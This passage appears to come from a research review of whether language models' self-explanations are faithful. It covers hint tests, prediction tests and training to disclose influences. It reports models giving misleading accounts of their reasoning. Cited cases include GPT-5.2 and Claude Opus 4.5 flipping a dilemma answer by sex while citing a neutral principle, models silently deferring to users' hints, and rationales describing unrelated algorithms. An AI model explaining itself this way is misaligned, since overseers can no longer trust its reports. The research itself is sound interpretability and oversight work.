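The smallest models clearly gave the least helpful explanations. Beyond the smallest models, larger models within the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families did not consistently give more helpful ones.

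In one misleading case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar on the same question. Such cases, which look like a model concealing a preference, don't seem typical. On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the altered question changed a person's education or occupation, but no more common when it changed sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures reflect the difficulty of putting a complicated judgement into words.

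The benefit also varied by task, from 6.0% of the possible improvement on the car dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. So although anyone can apply this procedure to any task, it is much more faithful on some tasks than on others.

Another model's explanation of an answer helped nearly as much as the model's own. Averaged by family, models' own explanations delivered 30.2% to 35.9% of the possible improvement, and explanations from other families delivered 28.0% to 33.2%. Models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across all five families, so models probably have some access to their own reasons, but explanations from other families provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

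### Whether the results conflict

A model can do well on the prediction test and badly on the hint test, because the prediction test averages over ordinary changes to the input, while the hint test examines a single influence that researchers suspect the model will leave out. Suppose a model judges patients by chest pain, age and heart rhythm, and gives those as its reasons. If a line added to the prompt says that a consultant thinks the patient is healthy, the model changes its answer but still cites only those three factors. Its explanations would help an observer predict its answers for most altered patients, but it would fail every hint test.

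Most of the disagreement is therefore about what to measure. The prediction test suits a user who wants to know how a model generally treats heart patients. An auditor who suspects that a model is deferring to its users can't rely on a good average score, because cases of deference may be rare in the test questions. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, scored models' explanations with two measures of faithfulness, one of them from Madsen and colleagues, and found that even these two can disagree substantially about which explanations are the most faithful.

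Some of the disagreement is factual. Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests are losing their value because capable models increasingly ignore hints. That may be true of the newest commercial models, but it wasn't yet true of gpt-oss-120b. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Before special training, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning improved an observer's predictions about altered questions by only 1.5 points on inference and on questions about justice. Hase and Potts had a language model write those questions and kept the ones where the model and the observer disagreed about the right answer, so their figure isn't directly comparable with Mayne and colleagues' results.

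A separate problem is that observers can sometimes predict a classifier's labels without explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the labels that ordinary text classifiers would give. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so an observer who always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, observers given only the class names, with no explanations, scored above 70%, because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four observers and lowered those of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers hid the class names to force observers to rely on the explanations, the best explanation was one that only revealed which hidden label stood for which class.

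This is a good reason to distrust an observer's raw accuracy, but it weakens Mayne and colleagues' result less. They subtract what the observer could predict without the explanation, so they don't credit the explanation with the observer's own knowledge. If observers tend to ignore explanations, the measured benefit is more likely to be too small than too large. The explanations in Poché and colleagues' experiments also came from attribution methods and separate models, so the results are only weak evidence of how well a model explains itself.

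### Training models to explain themselves

If self-explanations are only partly faithful, developers could train models to give more faithful ones. Developers can't collect true explanations to train on, but they can run the model on altered inputs and reward explanations that match how it behaves on them.

Hase and Potts do this for reasoning written before the answer:

1. Run the model on a question with a hint and without it.
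2. Give an observer the reasoning from the hinted version, and ask it to predict the answer without the hint.
3. If the observer is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning until the observer gets it right. Where the hint changed the answer, the rewritten reasoning says so.
4. Train the model to produce the successful reasoning and avoid the original.

After this training, an observer detected 87% of the hints that had influenced gpt-oss-120b on inference questions, up from 12%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. In the donut example, the trained model first argues that eating the donut was unacceptable, then writes that it will adjust its response to the user's view, and answers no. The method rewards the model for being open about such influence but not for resisting it, so the model may defer to users as much as before.

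The gain carried over to some new conditions. Hase and Potts score detection by the geometric mean of the share of real influences the observer catches and the share of harmless hints it correctly judges harmless. On kinds of hint excluded from training, this score rose from 35% to 70% for Qwen3-235B. When they trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on exam questions, the score rose by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets covering science, ethics and medicine.

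Training on hints helped less when the hint argued against an answer, such as a fake programming comment that marks one option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53% to 57% on these hints, compared with 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an answer. Training on hints also didn't help observers predict answers to general altered questions, and training on those questions didn't help with hints. Even direct training on general questions improved predictions by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from changes in the model's answers, not from its reasoning.

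Cheah and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to explain answers they had already given. In an example from the paper, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the text says Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might instead answer that Jordan wanted to take credit. Training rewards the model for mentioning an added word like "secretly" in its explanation if the word changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it didn't.

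Cheah and colleagues measure success by the correlation between whether an inserted word influenced the answer and whether the model mentioned it. Influential and harmless words were equally common in their data, so a model that got 80% of each right would score 0.6, and one that always or never mentioned the inserted word would score 0. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.536 and Qwen 0.404, and both also improved on two datasets kept out of training. But this training helped little with hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Llama scored 0.178 on them, and Qwen showed no comparable gain. Training on hints had no similar effect on random words for either model.

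Two details make the results less certain. For models trained on hints, the paper gives identical scores (0.664 and 0.607) for two different training methods, which is probably a mistake. Also, before training began, Cheah and colleagues listed the words that influenced the model's answers, and they never updated the list, so the rewards may have reflected decisions the model no longer made. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's answers moving towards the old list.

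*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* reports the broadest transfer between kinds of explanation. The study trained the Tulu-2 models to name the word that leave-one-out had ranked highest. On tweets, the smaller model's success rate rose from 12.0% to 30.0%, not far below that of leave-one-out. When the model could name any number of words, the rate rose from 21.6% to 45.1%. The larger model, trained only to name words, also became better at redacting them and at editing tweets to change the label. But all three kinds of explanation depend on finding the same influential word, so this transfer is a smaller step than the one from random words to a teacher's opinion.

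Sun and colleagues examined transfer between tests instead of between tasks. They had Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B write several chains of reasoning for each question, scored the chains with one test, and trained each model towards the chain that scored best. Four of the tests alter the written reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with meaningless symbols. The answer should stay the same after a paraphrase and change in the other three cases.

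Training on one of these tests raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Chance would give about 36. Some inconsistency is expected because a model whose answers don't depend on its reasoning passes the paraphrase test but fails the added-mistake test.

Another test alters the model instead of the text, making it unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Training on this test improved results on the other tests more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. The gains were small, though. On science questions, training on the meaningless-symbols test raised the unlearning score by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even training directly on unlearning raised it by only about 0.048.

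In all four studies, the gains carried over more easily to new datasets or closely related tests than to new kinds of influence. A developer could probably train a model to disclose one known type of influence on many tasks, but there is much less evidence that the model would then disclose an influence nobody thought to include in training.

### Information that never reaches the explanation

A model may be able to detect an influence and still not report it. Cheah and colleagues also trained their models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the truth rose from near zero to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. But when asked to explain their decisions, the same models were often generic and left out the words they had learned to detect.

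Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, found a similar gap inside the network. Their models write a rationale followed by a short claim that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid. During training, a simple classifier tries to predict the program's verdict from the model's internal states as the model writes the rationale, and the model learns to make the verdict easy to predict.

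In an experiment on computer code, the classifier read the correct verdict from the rationale's internal states 98.6% of the time. The claims were right and the prose was fluent, but the rationales described unrelated algorithms, so the classifier's high accuracy did not show that they were faithful. Low accuracy did not mean that the claims were wrong, either. In an artificial task, a model without the extra training always made correct claims, although the classifier could read the verdict only about 5% of the time.

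These networks were small, either GPT-2 or models with two to four layers, and large models write much better explanations of code. Ananthula and Kumarappan argue that limited capacity doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-2 failed in the same way as a network they trained from scratch. That comparison is too narrow to show how a large model would behave. The code experiment still clearly shows that a rationale can be unfaithful even when the model's internal states contain the right information.
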